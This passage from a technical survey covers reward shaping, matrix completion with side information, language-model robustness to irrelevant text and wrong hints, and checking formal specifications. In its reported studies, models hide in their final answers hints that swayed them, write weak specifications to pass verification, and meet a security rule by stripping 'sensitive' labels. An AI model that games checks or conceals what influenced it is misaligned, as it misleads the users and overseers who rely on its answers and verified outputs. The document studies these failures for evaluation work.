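Good advice in this form does the learner no harm, and the best possible potential makes the task almost trivial. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, points out that if the potential of each state equals its true value, the shaped task has a value of zero everywhere. In the corridor, those values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. Each step along the direct route then earns 0, while stepping back from B earns −0.19, so the robot can recognise the mistake immediately. However, the user must be able to say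 how promising each state is, and many people would find it easier to say which actions are good.

### A safety claim that failed

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) introduced a way to turn any such advice into a potential. The method, dynamic potential-based advice, starts with a reward the user chooses, such as 1 for every move to the right. A second learner gradually builds a potential for each state-action pair by learning to predict the discounted total of the advice with its sign reversed. The main learner receives the difference between successive potentials as its bonus. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the method still guaranteed that the best policy would not change.

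We have reason to doubt this claim. Once the potential has settled, the bonus equals the user's original advice on average, as intended. In the corridor, the robot would again receive a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal, which, as we have seen, makes pacing the best policy.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* identifies the error in the 2015 proof. When the bonuses along a route are added up, they cancel except for minus the potential at the moment of the decision. If the potential depends only on the state, this amount is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. Here the potential also depends on the action, so the learner has to add it back before comparing actions. The proof was wrong to use the potential at the start of training, which was zero and made the correction seem unnecessary, because that value applies only to the first decision.

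The paper demonstrates the failure on a grid of four squares. The learner got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the advice added 1 for moves away from it. Averaged over 50 runs, the learner with dynamic potential-based advice never settled on the shortest route, and starting with more exploration didn't help. Adding back the current potential fixed this. But when the advice was good, the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice.

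This happened because the potential kept changing. When the advice is always positive, the potential becomes increasingly negative as the second learner learns. The main learner therefore adds back a lower value than the one used in its earlier bonuses, which counts against the actions the user recommended.

The original experiments had used only good advice, on a 20-by-20 grid and on balancing a pole on a moving cart. The method sped up learning on both tasks, so the problem went unnoticed. A test with deliberately bad advice on four squares exposed it.

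### Advice that expires

The replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward unchanged. The learner estimates the value of each action from the real reward and separately estimates how much advised reward would follow it. To choose an action, it multiplies the second estimate by a weight and adds the result to the first. The weight starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode. After C episodes the advice has no influence, so a learner that would have found the best policy without it can still do so if it keeps exploring enough.

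Suppose the learner values two actions at 0.2 and 0.5, and the advice adds 1 to the first, multiplied by a weight that shrinks over time. When the weight is 1, the scores are 1.2 and 0.5, so the learner follows the advice. Once the weight falls below 0.3, the learner prefers the second action. The advice has the most influence early on, when the learner's own estimates are least reliable.

On the four-square grid, this learner found the shortest route despite the misleading advice. Good advice helped only a little because the task was so easy. On the larger grid and the pole task, good advice made the learner clearly faster than one without advice, while the corrected version of the older method gave no such benefit. The researchers did not test misleading advice on these two tasks, so the experiments give little evidence about how long recovery takes on harder problems.

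They also chose C to suit the quality of the advice. On the small grid it was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good, and on the larger tasks, where all the advice was good, it was 100 and 200. A user who doesn't know whether the advice is good cannot choose C this way. A C that is too small discards good advice while it is still useful, and one that is too large prolongs the harm from bad advice. On the 20-by-20 grid an episode can last 10,000 steps, so with C = 100 bad advice could waste up to a million steps before it expires.

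Ideally, a learner would keep a bonus only while it helps with the real task. Bahrpeyma's survey covers 21 methods that revise an added bonus during training, six of which provably preserve the best policy. None of the six selects its bonus by measuring performance on the real task, though Bahrpeyma notes that nothing in theory rules out such a method.

One of the six, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (2025), comes fairly close. It uses the learner's estimates to adjust the bonus so that actions that are worse for the real task stay worse after the bonus is added. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, it kept the benefit of an exploration bonus, which earlier corrections had lost. But its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

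### Noisy features in matrix completion

In some problems, the guarantee improves steadily with the quality of the side information. One example is matrix completion, the task of filling in a table, such as users' ratings of films, from a few known entries. This is possible only if the table has a simple structure, for example because a few tastes explain most of the ratings. Side information might include the users' ages and the films' genres.

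If these features explained every rating, the learner could write the whole table as XMYᵀ, where X holds the users' features, Y holds the films' features, and M determines how the two combine. With ten features for each user and ten for each film, the learner has to find only the 100 entries of M. But if the features miss something, such as a liking for a particular director, no choice of M can represent it, however many ratings the learner sees.

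*Using Side Information to Reliably Learn Low-Rank Matrices* (Chiang, Dhillon and Hsieh, 2018) adds a second table, N, for whatever the features leave out, so the estimate becomes XMYᵀ + N. The learner fits both parts to the known ratings, with a penalty on the complexity of each. A very high penalty on N makes the estimate depend only on the features, and a very high penalty on M removes their influence.

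Let D measure the size of the part of the true table that the features can't explain, and let n be the number of users or films, whichever is larger. Chiang and colleagues prove that the number of ratings needed is at most of order

min(D√n, D² ln n).

The table gives this value for 10,000 users and 10,000 films, or 100 million possible ratings. It leaves out factors for the accuracy required and the number of features, so the actual numbers would be higher.

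| Unexplained part, D | Order of ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (almost perfect features) | 9 |
| 10 | 921 |
| 100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 (useless features) | 1,000,000 |

The last figure, n^1.5, is also the best that any method can guarantee without features if it assumes nothing about which ratings are missing. Bad features therefore do not worsen the order of this guarantee. Methods that do make such assumptions can work with far fewer ratings, so the comparison is fair only when those assumptions are doubtful.

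Chiang and colleagues compared the three approaches on artificial tables with 200 rows and 200 columns, replacing some of the features with misleading ones. When many features were misleading, the learner that treated every feature as reliable did worse than the one that used none. Even when only 10% were misleading, the first learner's error never reached zero, however many entries it was given. The combined learner did about as well as the first when the features were perfect, and kept improving with more entries when they weren't.

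They also tested real data from Epinions, a review site where users mark each other as trusted or distrusted. The data had about 105,000 users, 807,000 marks and 41 features per user, such as how many positive reviews the user had written. Always predicting trust would be right for 85% of the marks.

| Approach | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trust the features completely | 91.4% |
| Ignore the features | 94.1% |
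| Combine both | 94.7% |

The combined approach helped here mostly by avoiding the 2.7-point loss from trusting the features completely. It gained only 0.6 points over ignoring them.

When the features are perfect, the combined learner needs on the order of ln n ratings, the same as a learner that relies entirely on the features. It needs more computation, because it must estimate a correction for the whole table as well as the small matrix M.

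The guarantee also assumes that the penalties suit the quality of the features, which the user rarely knows. Chiang and colleagues recommend hiding some known entries and choosing the penalties that give the best predictions of them. On Epinions they set aside a tenth of the marks to choose the penalties and another tenth for the final test. The method is reliable only if the hidden entries resemble those the learner must predict. If most of the known ratings come from enthusiasts, for example, the chosen penalties may work badly for everyone else.

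## Measuring what irrelevant text and wrong hints do to language models

Winnow and Hedge have proven limits on how much useless advice can worsen their performance. Language models have no such guarantee. Nobody can work out from a model's billions of weights how much an extra sentence could change its answer, so a user has to run the model with and without the text and compare the results. Shi and colleagues began this work in 2023 with a benchmark that added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. Average accuracy is the obvious thing to compare, but later experiments have found that it can hide most of the harm.

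### Nonsense before a question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested language models with text that carries no information. They made up words of three to eight random letters, discarded any that are common in English, and strung the rest together into ten blocks of 10,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). They put these blocks before questions from four benchmarks. Each model answered each question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, twice after each block.

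For each question, let Δ be the share of correct answers with the nonsense minus the share without it. Zhang and colleagues report three measures:

- The average change is the mean of Δ over all the questions.
- Instability is the mean of |Δ|, so gains and losses can't cancel out.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss of accuracy on the tenth of the questions with the lowest Δ.

Suppose a test has ten questions. The nonsense raises accuracy on one of them from 20% to 80%, lowers it on another from 80% to 20%, and doesn't change it on the other eight. The average change is zero, but the instability is 12 points and the worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

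Random sampling inflates instability and worst-tail degradation. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two batches of 20 answers will differ by about 13 points on average by chance. If every question were like this, the measured instability would be 13 points and the worst-tail degradation about 28, even if the nonsense had no effect.

Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from existing data. For each question, they draw one pretend baseline group and ten pretend nonsense groups from the 20 answers given without nonsense. Any difference between these groups must be due to chance. They calculate both measures on these groups, repeat the procedure 1,000 times, and subtract each measure's average from its value in the actual experiment.

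The table gives some of their results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The models answered without a separate reasoning stage, or with the shortest one available.

| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5% | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
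| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

The best models' average accuracy changed little across all four benchmarks, by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4. But an average can hide large losses on some questions. Grok's average on GPQA rose slightly, although it lost almost 23 points on its worst tenth of questions. Mistral lost over 53 points on its worst tenth. Gemini had the highest instability in the study, at 13.6 points, but much of that came from improvements that also show up in its average, so it is less of a hidden danger than the figure suggests.

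The noise correction matters most for the steadiest models. Noise accounted for 12.1 of the 65.3 points of Mistral's uncorrected worst-tail degradation, and for 16.8 of GPT-5.5's 28.9 points. With the correction, Mistral's degradation is more than four times GPT-5.5's, rather than a little over twice.

Subtracting the whole noise floor probably removes too much when the real effect is large, because chance then has less influence on which questions fall in the worst tenth. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used half of the answers to choose the worst tenth and the other half to measure the loss, which was 61.7 points for Mistral and 15.6 for GPT-5.5. The worst tenth of this benchmark contains only 19 questions, so all these figures are rough.

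A low degradation score can also be misleading if the model's accuracy had little room to fall. GPT-4.1 had a worst-tail degradation of only 5.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but it answered just 3.8% of them correctly to begin with.

It is hard to predict which questions will be affected. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, the changes in one model's accuracy on each question had on average no correlation with those in another's. Noise doesn't explain this, since each model's changes were fairly consistent between two halves of its own answers. A developer therefore can't use one model to find the questions that will be fragile for another. Which questions change also depends on the length of the nonsense. Ten tokens were enough to cause some instability, but for GPT-5.4 the resulting changes had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000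 tokens. GPT-5.4's accuracy tended to change more on questions where it was already unsure, but its uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

### Text that resembles the question

Real prompts are more likely to contain a search result on a similar subject or part of an earlier conversation than random letters. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of distracting text on 11 benchmarks: random documents, random chat histories, and passages that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. They removed any distractors that turned out to be helpful.

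Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score fell by 9% with random documents, 20% with chat histories and 38% with the lookalike passages. The largest fall was 81%, for the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

These percentages are relative, and they overstate the typical loss because Lee and colleagues average the scores with a harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight. The small model's score on one set of customer-service tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which accounts for most of the 81%. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, the small model's loss is 45% and Gemini's is 29%. The effects also vary widely between tasks. The lookalike passages reduced Gemini's score from 84 to 33 on questions that require combining facts from several articles, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. On the questions about articles, some of these passages may have suggested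 wrong answers, which would make them mistaken information and not just useless text.

Lee and colleagues also sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by how similar the two texts were in meaning. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models' reasoning got longer. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the models seem to have used the extra reasoning to check text that looked relevant. Tools such as a search program and a calculator raised the models' scores on clean prompts but lowered them on prompts with distractors, probably because the models accepted whatever the tools returned.

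### Less checking

Plainly irrelevant text can instead make reasoning shorter. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad mathematics problems, with and without a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before the problems.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
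| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The researchers also tried putting an unrelated problem earlier in the conversation and asking models to solve two problems at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest reduction in reasoning, 74%, on GPQA after an unrelated problem. Its accuracy fell by less than a point, so it had evidently been reasoning more than those questions required. But on the same benchmark, gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning by about two thirds after the Shakespeare text, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. In a closer study of 30 olympiad problems, the losses were mostly on the medium and hard ones.

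Most of the missing reasoning is checking. On easier mathematics problems, another model, Qwen3-32B, reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner with the Shakespeare, but the part after that answer, where the model would normally check its work, was 36% shorter.

Rodionov and colleagues showed that the irrelevant text itself was responsible. They took reasoning that was almost finished, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue it with different text at the start of the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text, 26% with 128 tokens of it, and 46% with 16,000. Words that often introduce reconsideration, such as "wait" and "alternatively", became less common. The model also gave higher confidence ratings to identical reasoning when the prompt contained irrelevant text. These effects are hard to see in the reasoning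 itself, where the model at most dismissed the Shakespeare in a few words.

### How an irrelevant sentence weakens an answer

These experiments measure only the models' answers. *The Intrusion Pathway* examines the internal calculations of five small models. It distinguishes five kinds of context by how they relate to the question. The table shows an example of each for a prompt that ends "The capital of Germany is". A model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores to probabilities. The last column shows how much the context changes the score of "Berlin".

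| Kind of context | Text added before the question | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden (contains the answer) | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual (asserts a wrong answer) | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
| Related (same relation, different subject) | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant (unrelated subject) | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
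| Random (no statement at all) | Calculator. | −0.2 |

A change of −2.3 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a tenth if no other score changed. In this example, the sentence about computers lowers the score of "Berlin" almost as much as the false claim about Munich does. The sentence about France raises it, although it contains no evidence about Germany, because it shows what kind of answer the prompt calls for.

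The paper traces part of the damage to a few attention heads. A head is a component that attends to earlier tokens and carries information forward from them. A model with 7 or 8 billion weights has about a thousand heads. To find the harmful ones, the researchers multiplied each head's attention to the irrelevant text by the fall in its support for the correct answer. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

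The interference works as follows:

1. Without the extra sentence, the intrusion heads attend mainly to the question and to the marker at the start of the prompt.
2. When the sentence is there, some of their attention moves to it.
3. The heads carry forward words such as "computers", which raises the scores of those words and others associated with them.
4. They also carry forward less of the support for "Berlin" that comes from the question, so its score falls.

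With the sentence about computers present, less of the model's information about Germany reaches the point where the model chooses its answer. That information stays intact at the word "Germany", and the sentence does little to oppose "Berlin" directly. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different model, which attended more to irrelevant numbers in arithmetic problems when it got the answer wrong. Copying words from the text can't be the full explanation, though, because the random letters in Zhang and colleagues' experiment shared almost no words with the questions or answers.

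The researchers then stopped about ten intrusion heads in each model from attending to the added text when the model chooses its next word, so the heads attended more to the rest of the prompt. The researchers chose these heads once, using simple factual questions, and left out any that the model relies on to find answers in helpful text. On four other tasks, this recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. For example, adding one irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy from 66% to 38%, and blocking the heads raised it to 51%. The average may be slightly too high, because it includes a 63% recovery on medical questions, for which an appendix comparing the remedies under identical conditions gives 45%.

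Blocking the heads did little harm when the text was helpful. In one test with 20 heads per model, it reduced the probability of the correct answer by at most 2.4%. Another test blocked 14 to 17 heads per model, including some that the first had left out. In that test, Qwen2.5-7B lost about a quarter of the increase in the correct answer's score that came from the helpful text. Blocking the same heads also made Qwen slightly worse with irrelevant text, so the method doesn't suit every model. The harm was clearer when a prompt contained both irrelevant and helpful text. Blocking access to all of it made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models.

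The method can't identify irrelevant text, so someone has to mark it, and a user who can do that could delete it instead. The method also requires access to the model's internals. The researchers tested it only on models of about this size that had not been trained to follow instructions.

### Wrong hints

Unlike irrelevant text, a wrong hint points to a particular answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer, which he picked at random. A model counted as adopting the hint if it switched to that answer.

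| Hint | Adopted | Reasoning acknowledged the hint when the model adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without authorisation | 54% | 79% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 47% | 78% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 34% | 54% |
| A data tag labels this as the answer | 26% | 70% |
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 11% | 36% |
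| The wrong answer is moved to position A | 3% | Not measured |

Each adoption rate is the number of switches divided by the 5,976 attempts for that kind of hint. Models switched most often when the hint claimed to reveal the official answer from a key or a grader. They switched less often when given a professor's opinion, and hardly at all when reminded of their own supposed earlier answer.

Averaged over the six kinds of hint, adoption rates ranged from 20% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 45% for Qwen3.5-27B. An accurate model can still adopt wrong hints often. MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 both answered about 87% of the questions correctly without hints, but DeepSeek-R1 adopted wrong hints twice as often.

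Each model answered each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may have happened by chance, possibly including much of the 3% in the last row. The hints were also always wrong, so a model that ignored every hint would get a perfect score, even though it would also ignore good evidence such as a real answer key. A fairer test would include correct hints from the same sources and count how often the model accepts those too.

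A wrong hint should be most persuasive when the model already finds the error plausible. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, a tempting wrong answer 0.3 and an implausible one 0.02. If a hint multiplies the odds of the answer it names by four, the tempting answer becomes twice as probable as the right one, because 4 × 0.3 is 1.2. The implausible answer only rises to 0.08 against 0.6, so the model keeps its original answer. Even an ideal reasoner that treated the hint as evidence would behave this way. Young chose wrong answers at random, so some were tempting and others absurd. People who give mistaken hints in good faith usually believe them, so their errors are probably more tempting than Young's, and models may adopt them at higher rates than those in the table.

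Users can't rely on a model's final answer to show that a hint changed it. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 88% of the models' reasoning traces but only 29% of their final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. A user who sees only the final answer may therefore take it as independent confirmation of the hint.

### Well-meant hints that break right answers

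A hint can do harm without containing a false statement. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write hints for larger models that answer questions about pictures. The hints point to the part of the picture that matters but must not reveal the answer. At least one must be an instruction to distinguish between two plausible alternatives.

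If a model has already recognized that a man is holding a tennis racket, a hint to check whether it is a racket or a bat may make the model less certain. The researchers therefore divide the results into four types, each with its own reward for the small model: 1 if the hint corrects a wrong answer, 0 if it leaves a right answer right, −0.5 if it leaves a wrong answer wrong, and −1 if it turns a right answer wrong.

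Hints that help the larger model can harm a more accurate one, even if their quality stays the same, because the more accurate model has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to break. If a model answers a fraction *a* of the questions correctly without hints, and hints repair a fraction *r* of its errors and break a fraction *h* of its right answers, its accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*. When *r* is 30%, a model that is right 60% of the time gains from hints as long as they break fewer than 20% of its right answers. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the limit is 3.3%.

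Hou and colleagues report that their hints raised the accuracy of three commercial models by 3.8 to 7.7 points on the benchmark they used for training, and by 3.3 to 11.5 points on three other benchmarks. The hints clearly corrected more answers than they spoiled. But these net gains don't show how many right answers the hints turned wrong, just as average accuracy doesn't measure instability.

### What the remedies cost

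An obvious remedy is to train models on prompts that contain distractors. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from a team at Yandex, describes using this remedy to reduce a problem that earlier training had caused. To teach the model to use long documents, the team had trained it on artificial questions that the accompanying documents always answered. The model improved on standard long-document tests but came to rely too much on documents. Adding documents that didn't contain the answer to factual questions lowered its scores by 30–40% compared with the same questions alone. After the team added training examples with irrelevant documents, the drop was only 10%.

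None of the added documents in that test were helpful, so a model that ignored them all would have shown no fall. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model still made full use of good documents. Training can also damage other abilities. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to imitate good answers to prompts with distractors, its combined score on prompts with lookalike passages fell from 41.6 to 27.5. On the questions about several articles, with random documents added, its score fell from 63.7 to 31.3. It also got much worse at competition mathematics.

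Reinforcement learning worked better. Lee and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers and for quoting the helpful part of the prompt, which discourages it from ignoring everything. The combined score with lookalike passages rose to 44.4. With random documents, the score on the questions about articles was 61.7, 2 points lower than before training. The reward for quoting requires training data in which somebody has marked the helpful passages.

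Having a model reason more is easier to try because it needs no training. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. On short factual questions, the degradation fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, probably because reasoning can't supply a fact that the model fails to recall. For GPT-5.4, a little reasoning removed much of the instability, but going from medium to high effort did not reduce worst-tail degradation further.

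Lee and colleagues conclude the opposite, that more reasoning makes models do worse when there are distractors. Their evidence is weaker because they found only that accuracy was lower where reasoning was longer, and lookalike text could cause both. Zhang and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning while keeping the text the same. More reasoning doesn't stop a model from using helpful text, so its main drawback is the extra time and money it takes. However, when the distractors closely resemble the question, a model may spend much of the extra reasoning on them.

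It can also be hard to get a model to reason for longer. Rodionov and colleagues tried a prompt that demanded maximum effort on olympiad problems placed after Shakespeare. It raised accuracy by about 3 or 4 points for two models but lowered it by 2 for gpt-oss-120b. They also added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of Gemma's reasoning. This raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare still in the prompt and to 71.8% when they removed it, so removing the text helped more than the extra checking alone. Gemma's accuracy on the problems alone was 72.7%.

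Deciding what to filter out is difficult, and the model doing the filtering can be distracted too. Lee and colleagues tested three methods in which a language model reorganises or condenses the prompt, and none improved the results much. The methods often left in some of the distractors and sometimes removed information that the task needed.

A user can estimate whether a filter is worthwhile. Suppose an irrelevant document lowers accuracy by 4 points and a useful one raises it by 30. The filter removes 90% of the irrelevant documents and, by mistake, 10% of the useful ones. Accuracy then rises by 3.6 points on prompts with an irrelevant document and falls by 3 on prompts with a useful one, so the filter raises overall accuracy only if more than about 45% of the documents are irrelevant. If the search program improves and only a quarter of its documents are irrelevant, the same filter lowers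 accuracy by about 1.4 points.

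## Checking specifications before a learner relies on them

The language models in Young's experiment rejected most of the wrong hints they received. A learner that has to satisfy a specification can't reject mistakes in the specification, because it is a binding instruction rather than evidence.

Suppose a user asks a language model for a sorting function and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A function that returns an empty list for every input satisfies this, since an empty list has no items out of order. A verifier, a program that checks proofs of correctness, would accept a proof that the function meets the specification for all inputs. The proof is valid, but it shows only that the function meets the specification, not that it sorts. People may even be more likely to miss the mistake, because having a proof gives them less reason to test the function.

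*Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (Cunha, 2026) describes a more realistic case. A message system puts failed messages in a queue whose contents often end up in less protected storage, so no message in that queue may carry the label "sensitive". GPT-5.5 produced a design that met this requirement by removing the label from sensitive messages when they failed. An automatic checker confirmed that the design was correct.

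### Six faults in one small specification

A good specification for sorting whole numbers needs two clauses. The output must be in ascending order, with equal neighbours allowed, and it must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The specification has no precondition (a restriction on the inputs the function has to handle). The table shows six ways to spoil this specification.

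| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant clause | Add: the output is as long as the input | None on the result, but there is more to prove |
| Vacuous clause | Add: some ascending list has the same items as the input | None, because this is true whatever the function returns |
| Contradiction | Require each item to be smaller than the next | No output is acceptable for the input 2, 2 |
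| Precondition that excludes valid inputs | Add: the input has no repeated items | The function may return anything for 2, 2 |
| Missing requirement | Leave out the clause about the same items | The function may always return an empty list |
| Wrong requirement | Require each item to be at least as large as the next | The function must sort in descending order |

Adding a vacuous clause to a specification is harmless, but such a clause is usually a failed attempt to express a real requirement. If the vacuous clause in the table replaced the other clause about the same items, the user would wrongly think the specification covered that requirement.

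A user soon notices if a specification's requirements contradict each other, because no function can pass. But if its preconditions contradict each other, no input satisfies them, so every function passes.

### Satisfiability, vacuity and known programs

A satisfiability check should confirm that the precondition allows some inputs and that each of them has an output that meets the requirements. Testing a single input can miss a contradiction. If a sorting specification requires each item to be smaller than the next, the input 1, 2 has an acceptable output, but inputs with repeats have none. Small cases are often enough to reveal such problems. Of the 40 lists of up to three items that use only the numbers 1, 2 and 3, 24 contain a repeat, so a program that tries them all will find the contradiction immediately.

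A user can check for vacuity by removing one clause at a time and seeing whether the specification now accepts any output that it rejected before. If it doesn't, the clause adds nothing, and the user can test it alone to see whether it is redundant or vacuous. The clause "the output is as long as the input" rejects some outputs on its own, so it is redundant and the user can safely delete it. The clause about some ascending list rejects none, so it is vacuous and the user should work out what its author meant.

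Neither check finds a missing or wrong requirement, since a specification can be satisfiable and free of empty clauses and still describe the wrong function. George, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, therefore also test whether a specification accepts correct programs and rejects wrong ones. Three programs are enough for the sorting example:

- A correct sort. The specification with the wrong requirement rejects it.
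- A function that always returns an empty list. The specification with the missing requirement accepts it.
- A sort that drops repeated items. The specification with the extra precondition accepts it.

When the task is to repair a program, the old version already provides a wrong program. A tool can produce more wrong programs by changing one operator at a time in a correct program, such as by changing "less than" to "greater than".

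These tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to include. If the function sorts customer records by surname, the user may expect customers with the same surname to stay in their original order. A user who forgot to specify this is also unlikely to test the specification with a wrong program that changes that order.

Cunha's remedy is to have a language model propose scenarios, which are short sequences of events, for the user to classify as acceptable or not. Recognising an unwanted result is easier than thinking of it in advance. Given just two scenarios written by hand, GPT-5.5 found the intended design for the message system on its first attempt. Across twelve design variants, scenarios led to the intended design more consistently than plain-language instructions did. However, designs based on very few scenarios sometimes fitted only those scenarios, and the scenarios the model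 proposed missed some behaviours.

### An audit with five properties

The sorting function is self-contained, but most real changes affect a program with many parts. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) studied specifications for 500 problems users reported in public software projects in *SWE-PROOF*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 each report and the project's code, and asked for a formal specification and a program that provably satisfied it. Three language models then tried to find faults in the specification, partly by running candidate programs through the verifier. A specification passed if a majority of these auditors accepted it on all five properties below. The last column averages the results for three verification systems.

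| Property | What it requires | Share of specifications that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound axioms | The assumptions about existing functions that the new code calls are true | 1.9% |
| Admissibility | The preconditions exclude no input that the corrected code should handle | 3.1% |
| Completeness | No wrong version of a function that the specification covers can pass | 3.9% |
| Soundness | The intended version of each function can pass | 13.1% |
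| Faithfulness | The specification covers every function that the report requires | 42.5% |

56% of the specifications passed, and most of the failures were in faithfulness. Suppose a user reports that names are out of order both on a web page and in the file exported from it. A specification could describe sorting on the page perfectly but leave out the exported file. Testing the specification against correct and incorrect versions of the page's sorting function would not reveal the omission.

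Writing its own specification did not help the model. It resolved 85.0% of the problems when it simply wrote the repair, and between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the verification system, when it wrote a specification. When Ma and colleagues supplied a correct specification, it resolved 95.1% on average. About 3 points of this gain came from learning which functions to change, and the other 7 from the rest of the specification. Stronger models have appeared since, so the failure rates may now be lower.

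A set of tests is also a specification, and it can have the same gaps. A repair counts as "resolved" here if it passed the project's hidden tests. For each repair that passed in the ordinary setting, auditors looked for an input on which it behaved differently from the human developers' repair. They found one for about 31.5% of the passing repairs. Counting these repairs as failures lowers the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. Some of the differences may be harmless, since a short report can allow more than one reasonable behaviour.

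Ma and colleagues describe their audit as evidence, not proof. A verifier can check a program against a specification because both are formal, but it can't check whether the specification matches what a person had in mind.

### Errors in published specifications

Specifications written by experts can be wrong too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a collection of 161 programming problems in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. Each problem comes with a human-written reference specification. They concluded that 80 of the 161 specifications were wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier automatic check had flagged only 18 entries.

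In 48 of the 80, the author had mistranslated the requirement into Lean. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" where the problem called for "if P, then Q". For example, a sorting specification might need to state that if the list has any items, the first is the smallest. With "and" in place of "if", it requires every list to have items, so no function can satisfy it for an empty list. Another 12 had errors in the order in which Lean combined the parts of a formula. In 21 cases, the author had misread the problem.

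Proving programs correct revealed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. For most of the others, the AI systems in the audit wrote programs and proved that they met the faulty specification. The best system did this for 34 problems. Most of the errors were found when a system wrote its own specification from the plain-language description and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. A designer could check an important specification the same way, by having a second person or model write one independently and investigating any difference.

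Differences between two specifications don't always indicate an error. For 13 of the problems, the plain-language description had more than one reasonable reading. A proof of equivalence can also be uninformative. CLEVER counted two specifications as equivalent if every program that satisfied one also satisfied the other. This is automatically true when no program can satisfy either, and two of the proofs in the audit succeeded for this reason. Requiring a program that satisfies each specification would rule out such proofs.

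A model that writes its own specification can pass verification more easily by writing a weak one. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. On average, 71.0% of the programs passed verification against the model's own specification, but only 44.1% passed with a specification that covered the whole requirement, so almost four in ten of the verified programs had an incomplete specification.

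Their scoring also rejects preconditions that are too strict. A model's guarantee about the output must be at least as strong as the reference's, but its precondition must be no stronger. For example, if the reference allows any list, a precondition that allows only lists without repeats gets no credit.

Qian and colleagues then had the models list every constraint in a requirement before writing the specification. The average share of the requirement covered rose from 71.6% to 77.6%, but the share of programs that passed verification fell from 71.0% to 65.6%. The share of fully successful answers rose only from 44.1% to 45.6%. A team that tracks only the verification pass rate would therefore mistake this improvement for a decline.

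### Deliberately weakened specifications

A weak specification does less damage when it guides a search than when it decides whether the result is acceptable. *Trace-Guided Synthesis of Effectful Test Generators* (Zhou, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents Clouseau, a tool that uses specifications to generate tests for software with known faults. A specification might state that a database returns the last value written before a request, while a weakened version states only that it returns some value written earlier.

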